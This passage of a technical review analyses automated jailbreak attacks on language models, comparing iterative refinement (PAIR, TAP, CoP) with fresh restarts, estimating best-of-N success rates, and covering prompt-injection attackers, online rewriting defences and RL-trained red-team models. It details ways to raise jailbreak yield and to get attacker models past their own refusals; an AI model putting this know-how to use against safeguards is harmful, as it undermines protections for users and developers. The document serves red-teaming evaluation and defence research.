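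Real requests differ in how hard they are to jailbreak. Hughes and colleagues ranked requests by how many random changes it took to jailbreak each one, and the rankings for different models typically had correlations of 0.6 to 0.8. A model protected by circuit breakers was an exception, with correlations of 0.3 to 0.5. Some requests therefore seem to be hard to jailbreak on most models, although the number of tries needed varied a lot.

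### The direct test on Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) compared refinement with fresh starts for each request. The Google DeepMind team was building monitors that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and needed an automated attacker to test them. An attack succeeded only if it got past the monitor and the target's reply was at least as harmful as the one a version of Gemini without safety training gave to the original request, so the attacker model couldn't succeed by making the request harmless.

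They took 100 requests and ran the loop 20 times on each, with up to ten rounds per run. In every round, the attacker model received its history, including whether each earlier attempt had passed the monitor and whether it had jailbroken the target. If M of the N = 20 runs on a request succeeded in the first round, the estimated success rate for T fresh starts is

1 − (1 − M/N)^T.

They compared this with the share of the same runs that had succeeded within T rounds of refinement, and added up the results for all 100 requests. Fresh starts did better for every T above 1. Kramár and colleagues point out that this doesn't contradict the results for PAIR, because Chao and colleagues never compared PAIR with fresh starts. For their main tests, Kramár and colleagues dropped refinement and used a single round.

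They then improved the attacker model's instructions with AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses language models in an evolutionary search. The first-round success rate rose from 20% to 26%, and fresh starts still did better for every T above 1. But this second comparison favours fresh starts, because the search selected instructions for their success in a single round, not for helping the attacker model learn from failure.

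In a third version, the attacker model also received, in each round, three randomly chosen successful and failed attacks from earlier rounds of other runs. Refinement now did better than starting afresh, but by a negligible margin, and Kramár and colleagues judged that it wasn't worth the added complexity and computation. Even this small gain may not mean fewer calls to the target, because the 20 runs were all attacking the same request. If the attacker model received a successful attack from another run, someone who wanted only one jailbreak could already have stopped.

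The estimate for fresh starts is also too low on average. M/N is a noisy estimate of the true success rate p, and the function 1 − (1 − p)^T is concave (its curve flattens as p rises), so overestimating p raises the result by less than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it. For a request with p = 0.02, ten fresh starts would succeed 18% of the time, but the formula gives an average of only 15% when p is estimated from 20 first rounds. About two-thirds of the time, none of those rounds succeeds, and the formula then gives a zero chance of success for any number of tries.

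Kramár and colleagues could have avoided this bias by calculating how often a random T of the 20 first rounds would include a success, as *Depth, Not Breadth* does for best-of-N sampling. If one of the 20 first rounds succeeded, a random ten would include it half the time, but Kramár and colleagues' formula gives 40%. Fresh starts did better despite the bias, so correcting it would widen their lead.

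Comparing the two methods over the same number of rounds also favours refinement, because its calls to the attacker model use more compute as the history grows. The experiment's main limit is that it covers only one type of harm and one attack setup. An attacker that makes better use of its history could get a different result.

### Predicting how far independent tries will go

The bias gets much worse when a tester tries to predict the results of more tries than they have made. Selecting stored tries at random no longer works, because there aren't enough of them. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* proposes a method called SABER for this case. SABER assumes that success probabilities across requests follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The expected share of requests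 still unsolved after N tries is then

Γ(α + β)Γ(β + N) / [Γ(β)Γ(α + β + N)] ≈ [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] × N^(−α),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers other than integers. The approximation holds for large N. It depends mainly on α, which describes how many requests have a success probability close to zero. If α is 0.3, ten times as many tries cut the unsolved share in half. If α is 1, they cut it to a tenth. One passage of the paper has this backwards and links a small α to fast growth, but its formulas are consistent with slow growth.

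The most accurate version of SABER in most tests starts from a measured success rate after n tries and extends it:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α.

An attack with a 60% success rate after 100 tries and an α of 0.3 would reach about 80% after 1,000. SABER fits α by maximum likelihood, which accounts for the noise in each request's results, so it doesn't treat a request as impossible just because 100 tries failed.

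The test used 159 HarmBench requests and covered three attacks, two targets and two judges. SABER's average error was 1.66 points in the main results, slightly above the 1.25 in the paper's introduction. The simpler formula that Kramár and colleagues used did much worse and never overestimated the true rate. For example, when random text changes were used on GPT-4.1-mini, the true rate after 1,000 tries was 92.6% with one of the judges. From 100 tries per request, SABER predicted 89.4% and the simpler formula predicted 77.2%.

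Jailbreak-R1, one of the three attacks, is a reasoning model trained to write jailbreaks. It is especially relevant to refinement because each of its attempts in this test was independent, so its results are effectively a fresh-start curve for a strong attacker model. On GPT-4.1-mini, it succeeded on 83.7% of requests within 20 tries and 93.3% within 50. From only ten tries per request, SABER predicted 84.3% for 20 tries and the simpler formula predicted 67.6%. If a refinement loop with the same attacker reached 80% in 20 calls, a tester using the simpler formula would conclude that it beat fresh starts by 12 points, when it actually did almost four points worse.

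SABER also offers an explanation for the power law that Hughes and colleagues observed. When most requests have succeeded, −log(ASR) is close to the share that have not, which SABER predicts will fall as N^(−α). *Escaping Alignment* argues that the exponent is not constant. In its model, the average success probabilities follow a roughly log-normal distribution, which implies fewer extremely hard requests than a Beta distribution, so success grows faster at large N. In tests on a small Qwen model, the exponent rose from 0.1 at two tries to more than 2 at several hundred.

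The log-normal model, fitted to 100 random changes per request, predicted the share of requests still unsolved after up to 10,000 changes to within a factor of about 1.2. SABER's Beta distribution was off by a factor of 1.7 on one Qwen model and about 2 on another. The log-normal and Beta models were about equally accurate on the smaller Qwen model up to roughly 300 changes, so their disagreement matters little for the budgets of most refinement loops. In any finite test set, the unsolved share falls exponentially once only the hardest request remains, and a tester could mistake this for a general property of the target.

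Both models assume that every request will succeed eventually. In *Escaping Alignment*, up to 43 of 400 requests never succeeded under the stricter judging rules, even with up to 10,000 random changes. Results depend heavily on the judge, since one marked 4.4% of replies as harmful and another only 0.3%. In a human check, 14% of the first judge's positives and 79% of the second's were actually harmful. Feedback has the most room to help on requests like these 43, since more independent tries achieve almost nothing. *Escaping Alignment* doesn't predict how PAIR would do on them, because the paper's model requires every try to be independent.

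### Randomness in the target

Refinement treats a failed attempt as evidence that the prompt needs to change, but a good prompt can fail by chance. Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, measured the effect of chance by sending each of 384 attacks to GPT-4o 50 times, with a new random seed each time. Most attacks almost never worked, while others had much higher success rates. A single try is a poor way to tell them apart. Suppose one prompt works 30% of the time and another 10%. If a tester sends each once, the results match 66% of the time. When they differ, the weaker prompt looks better about one time in five.

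Remembering failures is less useful when a framing that fails once might work on another try. Suppose an attacker model can choose from ten ways to frame a request, and only one of them can work. If that framing always works, an attacker that never repeats a framing will find it within ten tries, while one that starts afresh each time, and so may repeat framings, will find it only 65% of the time. If the framing works only 20% of the time, their success rates are 20% and 18%. The advantage nearly disappears because the first attacker abandons the right framing after one failure.

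Success rates of this size are realistic. Hughes and colleagues retried text prompts that had worked once, and they worked again about 30% of the time on average (the overall figure of about 20% also covers images and audio). The average ranged from 15% on Gemini 1.5 Pro to 46% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the target's temperature was zero, most prompts either almost always worked or almost always failed. A single failure is then much stronger evidence about the prompt, so memory should be more useful in tests at temperature zero than against a deployed model that samples its replies.

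Lowering the temperature also removes some of the attack's lucky successes. For best-of-N sampling with text, the drop in success rate ranged from 0.7 points on Claude 3 Opus to 27.7 points on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Testers therefore need to use the same temperature for both methods when comparing refinement with fresh starts, and the result may not hold at other temperatures.

A program could instead send every prompt several times before deciding what to change. Freenor and colleagues tested whether this gives better feedback. They picked pairs of similarly worded attacks with very different success rates over 50 tries, and asked a language model to use the differences to improve the attacker model's instructions. The improved instructions produced more successful attacks than instructions based on pairs in which one attack succeeded and the other failed when each was tried once. But measuring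 the original attacks took 19,200 calls to the target instead of 384, and the experiment does not show that the better feedback is worth 50 times as many calls.

A tester who needs only one success is more likely to get it by using each target call on a new prompt than by repeating one prompt. Suppose half of all new prompts work 20% of the time and the rest never work. Ten different prompts will produce at least one success 65% of the time. One prompt sent ten times will do so only 45% of the time, because half of the time the tester has picked a prompt that can't work. In general, if the success rate p varies between prompts, the average of (1 − p)^M is at least (1 − average p)^M, so M repeats of one prompt are at least as likely to all fail as M new prompts.

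*Escaping Alignment* estimates that resending the same prompt works nearly as well as trying new random changes until the number of repeats approaches a limit that depends on the model. The fitted limit is about 2 for Llama 3.1 8B and 15 for Gemma 2 9B. Some resending can therefore make sense if a repeat takes fewer resources than a new prompt.

### Rewriting or resampling on a fixed compute budget

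Sending the same prompt again takes less computation than refining it, because it needs no call to the attacker model. In *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) studied how to divide a fixed amount of computation between improving a prompt and drawing more replies to it. They ran five attacks, including PAIR and the token search of Zou and colleagues, on four open models and 100 HarmBench requests. They saved the prompt from every step and drew many replies to each, which let them calculate how different divisions of the budget would have performed.

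With Vicuna 13B as the attacker and Llama 3.1 8B as the target, one step of PAIR took as much computation as 35 replies of 256 tokens, although the paper's separate operation counts imply a ratio of about 26. A rewrite therefore has to improve the prompt substantially to pay for itself. Suppose the current prompt works with a small probability p, and a rewrite that costs as much as c replies would raise this to p′. If the remaining budget would pay for B replies, rewriting is worthwhile when approximately

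p′/p > B/(B − c).

For c = 35, the rewrite has to make the prompt about 1.5 times as likely to work if B = 100, and eight times as likely if B = 40, because the rewrite then leaves enough budget for only five replies.

Shifting computation towards sampling raised success rates by up to 37 points at equal computation, and in some cases matched the original attack with about a hundredth of the computation. These gains don't show that PAIR's rounds are wasteful, because the baseline took only one reply, at temperature zero, at the end of each attack, whereas PAIR normally judges the reply in every round and stops at the first success. The 35-to-1 difference in computation between a round of PAIR and a repeat also disappears if a tester counts target calls instead, since each uses one.

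To test whether feedback improves prompts, Beyer and colleagues drew 50 replies to the prompt from each step and compared the success rate with that of the first step's prompt. They had suspected that PAIR succeeds mostly because each step is another try, not because the prompts get better. For most of the attacks, later prompts were little better than the first, but prompts improved consistently in the token search and to a lesser extent in PAIR. The token search mainly made refusals less common, without making the answers that got through more harmful.

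PAIR's improvement is compatible with the result on Gemini. Prompts written in one refinement run tend to be similar because the attacker model has the earlier ones in its context. If their shared framing can't work on a particular request, they are likely to all fail. Ten fresh prompts can therefore include a success more often than ten refined ones, even if the refined prompts are slightly better on average.

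Testers can also refine a single prefix and reuse it across many requests. Hughes and colleagues used a variant of PAIR to write a prefix that can go in front of any request, refining it for up to 30 rounds on batches of four requests. They then added the finished prefix to best-of-N sampling. This raised the final success rate by 12 points on GPT-4o and 27 on Gemini 1.5 Pro, though the text version of the refinement step didn't work on Claude models. The search for a prefix takes few calls compared with 10,000 tries on every request. The comparison doesn't show how much feedback contributed, because they didn't test the best of several prefixes written without it.

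### When feedback should help

An attacker that receives feedback can always ignore it, so an ideal attacker would never do worse with feedback than without it. If a real attacker does worse with feedback, it is using the feedback badly. For a given request, refining is better than starting afresh when the next rewrite is more likely to work than a new first-round prompt.

A rewrite clears this bar more easily on a hard request than on an easy one. In the earlier example, a rewrite that works 4% of the time doubles the chance of success on the hard requests but is far worse than a fresh prompt on the easy ones, where a fresh prompt works half the time. The difficulty of a request isn't known in advance, but several failures make it much more likely that the request is hard. It therefore makes sense to begin with a few fresh prompts and refine only on the requests where they all fail. PAIR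 instead refines each failed prompt straight away, although its many short parallel streams also provide many fresh starts.

Feedback is also more useful when refusals differ according to their cause or when, as with Anvil, an attack can keep partial progress. Some comparisons that match the number of attempts favour it. In *CoER*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker to plant up to three prompt injections in the material that an agent reads during a task. Across 1,187 cases, the attacker succeeded 38.75% of the time with the full history of the run and 29.57% without any memory of it. The nine-point gap is well outside sampling error.

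But only part of this gain seems to come from learning about the task at hand. When the attacker received the history of a different task, its success rate fell by only 2.78 points and was still more than six points higher than that of the version without memory. The attacker had learned to write injections with a history in its input, so it may have done worse without one partly because the input was unfamiliar. After a failed injection, the agent's run continues with its earlier actions still in effect. The attacker can't return to the starting point, so the experiment compares two ways to continue a run, not refinement with a restart.

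*SIR* (2026) compares two versions of an attacker that targets agents operating a computer. Both had ten rounds, but in one version an analyser also studied failed runs to find out what had exposed the attack, such as phrasing that sounded like a command, and proposed strategies to get around it. Adding these strategies raised the success rate. Because the attacker can reuse them, some of the gain may come from knowledge carried over from other tasks rather than from refining a particular failed attempt. The analysis also takes model calls that don't count towards the ten rounds.

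The evidence for jailbreak loops is thinner. TAP may have outperformed restarted chains because those chains were short. Maple and colleagues' results imply a gain for Mistral 7B but none for Qwen. Sabbaghi and colleagues compared their search, which is guided by token probabilities, with other attacks but not with fresh starts by the same attacker.

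## Why single runs stall or degenerate

PAIR stops each stream after three rounds because Chao and colleagues found that successes were most likely in the first or second round, and that further rounds, up to the twelfth, added less and less. In streams of more than 50 rounds, performance fell because the attacker model got stuck repeating the same output.

PAIR stops at the first success, so extending a stream can't reduce the number of jailbreaks it finds. The fall probably reflects a fixed budget. With 120 target calls, a tester can run 40 streams of 3 rounds or 2 streams of 60. If the last 50 rounds of each long stream are repeats, the second plan wastes 100 of the 120 calls.

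### Hard requests or a failing attacker

The diminishing returns up to round 12 are harder to interpret, because the easy requests drop out first even if the attacker model never gets worse. Sabbaghi and colleagues extended PAIR to 15 rounds against Llama 2 7B, and it found two jailbreaks after the third round. Those two made up 11% of its total, which implies about 16 in the first three rounds. On their usual set of 50 requests, that leaves about 34 unsolved after round three. Twelve more rounds on each of those produced only the two later jailbreaks, or about one for every 200 rounds.

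The difficulty of those 34 requests explains only part of the plateau. Sabbaghi and colleagues' loss-guided method used the same attacker model, Mixtral, and succeeded on 30 of the 50 requests (60%). With better feedback and more computation, Mixtral could therefore succeed on at least a dozen of the requests on which PAIR failed.

Even on a single request, the success rate can fall from round to round without the attacker getting worse. Suppose half of the streams use a framing that works 40% of the time in every round, the other half use one that never works, and no stream changes its framing. The success rate among the streams still running falls from 20% in the first round to 15% in the second and 11% in the third, because streams with the good framing succeed and stop. A new stream would still have a 20% chance of succeeding in its first round.

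*Quantifying LLM Safety Degradation Under Repeated Attacks Using Survival Analysis* (Topol, 2026) treats the time to a jailbreak the way medical researchers treat the time until a patient relapses. The natural measure is the hazard, the probability of success in round k given that the first k − 1 rounds failed. A tester who runs many streams on one request can compare the hazard in later rounds with the hazard in the first. If it is lower, a fresh stream is a better use of the next call, whatever the cause. Kramár and colleagues made nearly this comparison on Gemini, and fresh starts did better at every depth above one round.

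### Repetition

A PAIR attacker receives its own earlier prompts in every round. Language models tend to continue the patterns in their input, so each near-copy of an earlier prompt makes another one more likely. Stock refusals make the history even more uniform and contain nothing that would prompt a different approach. When the history outgrows the context window, the program drops the oldest rounds, which are probably the most varied. The attacker model may then receive only recent repeats.

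PAIR's sampling settings could also keep the attacker repeating the same prompt. The attacker samples at temperature 1, which encourages variety, but its top-p setting of 0.9 limits it to the most probable tokens, keeping just enough of them to cover 90% of the probability. If the next token of a copied prompt has a probability of 95%, it is the only one left. If every token in a 100-token prompt had that probability, the attacker would copy the prompt exactly every time, compared with 0.6% of the time (0.95^100) without top-p. Chao and colleagues don't trace the cause of the loop, so this is only a possible explanation.

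Repeats were especially wasteful in the PAIR tests, because the target ran at temperature 0 and was unlikely to answer the same prompt differently.

### Drift away from the request

After a few refusals, PAIR also tends to move away from the original request. Sabbaghi and colleagues observed this in their long runs and attribute it to the lack of a useful signal. The only feedback the attacker model gets is that the target refused. It can avoid the next refusal by disguising the request better or, more easily, by asking for something less harmful.

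Small losses of meaning add up over a long chain. If each rewrite had a 95% chance of preserving the request, and the attacker never recovered what it had lost, 86% of chains would still be on topic after 3 rewrites, 46% after 15 and 8% after 50. PAIR should do better because its standing instructions repeat the objective in every round. Sabbaghi and colleagues give examples of drift but don't report how often it happens, so it is unknown how much drift contributes to the plateau.

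TAP removes off-topic prompts before they reach the target. PAIR does not, and in its pseudocode the judge receives the current prompt and the reply, with no separate comparison to the original request. An off-topic prompt can therefore waste a round, or end the stream because the target gave a harmful answer to a different question.

### Successes with little in them

A run can also end too early, when the judge accepts a reply that contains almost nothing useful. StrongREJECT, a jailbreak benchmark, calls these replies "empty jailbreaks". The target might agree to help but offer only generalities, or continue a story without including the requested information. Because the loop stops at the first reported success, the attacker model has no chance to improve on such a reply.

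These replies were hard to detect in the PAIR tests because the target generated only 150 tokens, or roughly 110 words. A judge can identify agreement in such a short opening, but often can't determine whether useful detail would have followed. The limit can also hide a real jailbreak if the harmful part would have come after the cutoff.

Comparing measures of success gives some idea of how large the problem might be. *Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization* (Kaneko, Talat and Baldwin, 2025) reports three success rates for PAIR against an undefended Llama 3 70B: 98% by Llama Guard, 81% by a rule-based check, and 69% by a measure based on BERTScore, which compares texts by meaning. Empty replies may account for some of the gap, but BERTScore can also miss a harmful answer that differs from the reference text.

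### Refusals by the attacker

The attacker model is usually safety-trained too, and may refuse to write the attack. In *CoP*, Xiong, Chen and Ho (2025) tested 400 HarmBench requests, and their attacker refused 16. Thirteen of these were "standard" requests, which state the harmful goal without further context. More rounds don't help if the attacker always refuses a request, so these refusals could have lowered the attack success rate by up to four percentage points. Xiong and colleagues avoided them by having the attacker first write an intermediate version of the request.

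Reasoning can make refusals more common. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) used GLM-4.7-Flash, a small open model, to write attacks and refine them with PAIR. The researchers switched off the model's reasoning because it led to refusals. They had left it on earlier, when the same model revised the red-teaming instructions, so the problem seems to have been specific to writing attacks. Not all reasoning models have this problem, since DeepSeek-R1 was a very effective attacker in tests by Hagendorff and colleagues.

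The wording of the instructions may also matter. Feffer and colleagues derived 45 sets of instructions from five real templates and ran 22,500 attacks with them. Attacks succeeded 15.1% of the time when the instructions defined the harm in question, compared with 18.7% when they didn't. The success rate was 21.7% when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they didn't. The researchers suggest that a formal definition may trigger refusals, whereas an example gives the attacker something to imitate. But the definitions and examples came with the templates, so other differences between the five could explain both results.

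An attacker's refusal can easily be mistaken for robustness in the target. If the program records it as a failed round, the success rate falls even though the target received no attack. And if the refusal stays in the attacker's chat history, the attacker is likely to refuse again. A better approach is to discard the refusal, sample again, and report the number of refusals separately.

### A defence that learns from the attack

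In all of these failures the target stays the same. Kaneko, Talat and Baldwin designed a defence that changes while the attack is running. A small language model rewrites every incoming prompt before the target receives it. The researchers first train this rewriter to recover the original harmful request from a disguised one, then use reinforcement learning to reward rewrites that lead the target to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones well.

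During use, whenever the target refuses a prompt, the system treats that prompt as harmful and updates the rewriter so that the target is more likely to refuse similar prompts. A refinement loop keeps sending variations of prompts that have just failed, so it supplies the defence with training data.

A stream of near-duplicates could also push the rewriter too far in one direction. To prevent this, the system splits each update g into a part that points the same way as recent updates, g∥, and a part that is new, g⊥. The update it applies is

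g′ = 0.01 × g∥ + g⊥,

so 99% of the repeated part disappears. Without this damping, the attack success rate on Llama 3 was 10.9 points higher, a larger effect than removing any other component had.

The researchers tested the defence on 2,000 harmful requests mixed with harmless ones. PAIR had up to 20 rounds per request and TAP up to 40 prompts, and both could adapt to the defended system. The rewriter's training had excluded prompts from the attack under test. These are the success rates according to Llama Guard:

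| Target | Attack | No defence | Rewriter without updates | Rewriter with updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | PAIR | 69% | 43% | 30% |
| GPT-4o mini | TAP | 62% | 41% | 24% |
| OLMo 2 13B | PAIR | 88% | 58% | 32% |
| OLMo 2 13B | TAP | 78% | 50% | 35% |
| Llama 3 70B | PAIR | 98% | 61% | 31% |
| Llama 3 70B | TAP | 91% | 45% | 32% |

The fixed rewriter accounts for more than half of the reduction in every row, and the updates account for another 13 to 30 points. It is less clear how much of the updates' contribution comes from blocking an attack in progress. The system updates once every five inputs, so a 20-round PAIR run would trigger only about four updates by itself. The rewriter also kept learning throughout the test set, and by the later requests it had adapted to PAIR's general style. The updates helped against two attacks that don't refine their prompts, which also suggests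 learning across requests.

Some evidence suggests an effect within runs. Researchers tracked the target's replies at each step of LLMStinger, an attack that trains its attacker model on feedback. Under a competing defence, the replies gradually moved from refusals towards harmful answers. With online updates, they stayed close to refusals throughout.

The defence didn't worsen answers to harmless prompts, as measured by perplexity, a score for how well the output fits a reference answer. But perplexity doesn't directly count wrongful refusals, and the update rule could make them more common. If the target wrongly refuses a harmless prompt, the system learns to refuse others like it. Two further training terms limit this by keeping the rewriter close to its original state and replaying old examples. The system also detects refusals by searching for 208 phrases, so an evasive reply without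 any of them triggers no update.

With such a defence, the result depends on the order of attacks. A success rate measured in the first round no longer predicts how well fresh starts would do later, because the target has changed. A tester can detect this by resending an early prompt that worked at the end of the test, several times to allow for chance. If it now always fails, the attacker is not the only cause of the plateau.

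### Restarts and short chains

A restart clears the attacker's record, which removes repetition and drift and gives the stream a new chance at a good framing. It doesn't help with a request that the attacker always refuses or against a defence that keeps what it has learned.

How long to continue before restarting depends on the yield per target call. If F(K) is the probability that a stream succeeds within K rounds, and F(0) = 0, a policy of restarting after K rounds yields

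F(K) / [(1 − F(0)) + (1 − F(1)) + … + (1 − F(K − 1))]

successes per call. The denominator is the average number of rounds a stream uses, since successful streams stop early. In Maple and colleagues' tests on Mistral 7B, the average strategy succeeded on 20% of requests within one round, 40% within two and 59% within three. The yield is therefore 0.20 for one-round streams, 0.22 for two rounds and 0.25 for three, so continuing to the third round was worthwhile. These figures mix easy and hard requests. That makes the later rounds look worse than they are, which only strengthens the case for continuing.

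The result on Gemini was the opposite, so no single depth suits every target. PAIR's three-round limit comes from tests on Vicuna, which is easy to jailbreak. Sabbaghi and colleagues found that a larger share of their successes came late when the target had stricter safety training, though their method had a better signal than PAIR does.

Restarts may matter even more in conversational attacks. ActorBreaker's success rate on GPT-4o fell by more than half when Zhang and colleagues removed its restarts, though they tightened its other limits at the same time.

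### Falling back to the best earlier prompt

CoP (Composition-of-Principles) takes a less drastic approach than a restart. Its attacker model combines rewriting principles supplied by people, such as expanding a prompt or changing its style. A judge scores the target's reply from 1 to 10 and the new prompt's similarity to the original request. The new prompt becomes the basis for the next round only if its reply beats the best score so far. Otherwise the program goes back to the best earlier prompt.

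This should reduce repetition, because the attacker works from one good prompt instead of a growing record of failures. It also limits drift, since the program discards any prompt whose similarity score is too low. But the similarity check runs after the target has replied, so unlike TAP's check it saves no target calls. It also runs after the success check, so a drifted prompt with a high enough success score can still end the search.

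If the target flatly refuses every prompt, every reply scores 1 and no prompt beats the first one. The fallback then makes each round another independent rewrite of that first prompt, so the search cannot move away from a bad starting point.

Xiong and colleagues report high success rates with a limit of 20 rounds, including 78% on Gemini 1.5 Pro and 88.75% on GPT-4 Turbo. Successful attacks averaged only 1.36 target calls on Gemini and 1.51 on GPT-4 Turbo. The fallback can't make a difference before the third call, and these averages mean that at most 18% of the successes on Gemini and 26% on GPT-4 Turbo took that many. Most of CoP's advantage on these models must therefore come from its first prompts.

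On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, CoP succeeded on 19 of 50 requests, PAIR on one and TAP on none. CoP's successes took 16.08 calls on average. If every round had the same small chance of success, the successes would be spread evenly over the 21 possible calls and average about 11. If some requests were easier than others, they would tend to succeed early and pull the average lower still. An average of 16 means that later rounds were more productive than early ones, as expected if the search builds on its progress.

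This depends on each round using one target call, as in the pseudocode. Elsewhere the paper describes restarting the whole process after a drift, which would raise the average number of calls without any learning. Even if the later rounds were better, the fallback is only one possible cause. Testing a version of CoP that always continued from its latest prompt would show how much the fallback adds.

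### Budgets that adapt

A program can decide how many rounds to give each request based on what it has learned so far, but this makes the risk harder to measure. When a run stops at round 10 without success, the tester knows only that a jailbreak would have taken more than 10 rounds. Counting the request as safe understates the risk, and leaving it out also biases the result.

Survival analysis handles such incomplete observations, and one research group has applied it to language models in several papers. In *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2026) estimate how many replies a model can generate to a prompt before one is unsafe, and divide a limited sampling budget among prompts to make the estimate more precise. Feldman and Romano's *How Many Iterations to Jailbreak?* (2026) introduces a method called DAPRO and addresses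 dynamic budgets for multi-turn evaluation.

*How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (Maor Lotan, Feldman and Romano, 2026) presents PROBE, the group's latest method, which works on tasks that arrive one at a time. PROBE first predicts an upper bound on the number of steps a task will take. It then continues an unfinished run up to that bound with a known probability π, and otherwise stops it. To compensate for the stopped runs, it counts each run it observes exceeding its bound 1/π times. If π is 1/4, for example, three such runs count as 12. A second correction uses predicted outcomes for the stopped runs to reduce the noise. Unused budget carries over to later tasks.

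The program has to choose at random which runs to stop. If it stopped runs because their judge scores looked poor, those runs would be harder than the rest, and scaling up the results from the others would give the wrong answer. A tester who wants to save calls by abandoning unpromising attacks therefore needs to continue a random sample of them.

In tests on software engineering, information retrieval and instruction following, PROBE's bounds were tighter than those of a simpler calibrated method and held for closer to the intended share of tasks. These tests didn't involve jailbreaks, and PROBE improves estimates of how long success takes without making success more likely. An upper bound also works poorly for a strong target, because no finite bounds can hold for 90% of requests if more than 10% can never succeed. Developers need evidence that a model will withstand at least a certain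 number of tries, and Davidov and colleagues' lower bound is closer to that.

The guarantee also needs a lot of data. PROBE's formula includes an allowance for chance. At 95% confidence and a minimum π of 10%, this allowance is about 25 percentage points for 1,000 tasks and about 78 points for 100 tasks, the size of JailbreakBench.

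## Trained attackers and the loss of variety

A restart discards whatever a stream has revealed about the target. Reinforcement learning (RL) stores some of that information in the attacker model's weights. After each batch of attacks, training adjusts the weights to make prompts like the successful ones more likely.

Training can greatly improve an attacker. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, NVIDIA researchers trained Qwen3 8B, a small open model, to attack other models. Its average success rate rose from 34% to 85% on the goals used in training, and from 21% to 29% on goals left out of training.

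Some trained attackers still read the target's replies during an attack. Others, such as SEMA, write all their messages for a conversation in advance, so the target's feedback affects them only during training.

### Why a success reward favours repetition

Suppose an attacker chooses framing k with probability π_k, and that framing succeeds with probability s_k. If each success earns a reward of 1, the expected reward is

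π_1 s_1 + π_2 s_2 + … + π_K s_K.

The attacker maximises this sum by always using the framing with the highest s_k. If two framings succeed 40% and 35% of the time, an even mix averages 0.375 per attack, while the first alone averages 0.40. The sum does not reward variety, even if the second framing exposes a different weakness.

Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, give the best policy under such a penalty. It makes each prompt's probability proportional to

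(original probability) × exp(s/β),

where s is the prompt's expected reward and β is the strength of the penalty. If the two framings start out equally likely, β = 0.1 gives a split of about 62% to 38%. With β = 0.01, the first framing becomes 148 times as likely as the second, although its success rate is only five points higher.

Many recent attackers use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares several attacks on the same request. Each attack's advantage, which determines how strongly the update favours it, is

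A_i = (r_i − mean reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards).

If 4 of 16 attacks succeed, each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. Four copies of one successful attack get the same advantages as four unrelated successful attacks, but the copies all push the weights in the same direction, so the next batch will probably contain more of them. Once all 16 attacks succeed, every advantage is zero, and this reward does nothing to restore the framings the attacker has dropped.

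### What embedding distance measures

Most studies measure variety with embeddings, which represent texts as lists of numbers so that similar texts get similar numbers. The usual diversity score is the average of 1 − cos(e_i, e_j) over all pairs of attacks, where e_i and e_j are the embeddings of the two attacks in a pair, so identical attacks score 0.

This score can mostly reflect what the attacks ask for. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CoFiBreak*, had a language model combine 50 AdvBench requests with known jailbreak strategies, then compared the resulting prompts. One embedding model gave these average similarities for a set of five strategies:

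| What the two prompts share | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Request and strategy | 0.72 |
| Request only | 0.65 |
| Strategy only | 0.35 |

Changing the strategy lowered the similarity by 0.07, while changing the request lowered it by 0.37, so an attacker that puts every request into the same template can look varied just because the requests differ. When Song and colleagues pooled each attacker's attacks on all AdvBench requests, ADV-LLM scored 0.305 and their own attacker scored 0.372. After they removed the part of the embeddings that identifies the request, ADV-LLM's score fell to 0.004 and their attacker's to 0.363. The correction removes only linear information, so some trace of the request may remain.

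Different wording can also hide a repeated idea. Yun and colleagues found that an earlier method's attacks had a fairly high embedding distance even though they clustered in a few categories of harm. Several were different ways of asking how to find someone's home. The researchers therefore also calculated a categorical distance, which is in effect the chance that two randomly chosen attacks fall into different categories. This measure works for attackers that are free to pursue any kind of harm, but it can't compare attacks on a single fixed request, because those all belong to the same category. For these, a tester has to label the strategies, usually with another language model, which can also make mistakes.

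### Rewarding attacks for being different

OpenAI tried to reward variety directly in December 2024. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, gave the attacker a wide range of goals, each with its own automatically written grader and an example attack to stay close to. In the full method, the attacker also made several attempts at each goal in sequence. Every attempt after the first earned a reward of

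1 − (highest similarity to any earlier attempt).

One version calculated the similarity after removing the part of the embeddings related to the goal, so that the reward depended on style. The program multiplied this reward by the reward for success, which left little to gain from an unusual attack that failed. It also penalised long attacks, because the attacker could otherwise look original by adding irrelevant text. The jailbreak tests used GPT-4 Turbo as the target and gave these averages over three training runs:

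| Attacker | Success | Overall diversity | Style diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, with one example | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Trained for success only | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Earlier method with a novelty reward | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Varied goals, graders and examples | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Also rewarded for overall difference | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Also rewarded for difference in style | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

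Training for success alone removed nearly all the variety, and the new rewards brought much of it back with a moderate drop in success. But these success rates count any reply that a general moderation filter flagged as harmful. When Beutel and colleagues checked whether the attacks achieved their assigned goals, 15% did in the version with varied goals and graders, and only 3% did in the versions that also rewarded difference. Most of the varied attacks had lost the original request, so they are degenerate prompts for a tester who wants that request answered. Beutel and colleagues also noticed that attacks from the earlier novelty method looked fairly uniform to a human reader, despite seemingly high diversity scores.

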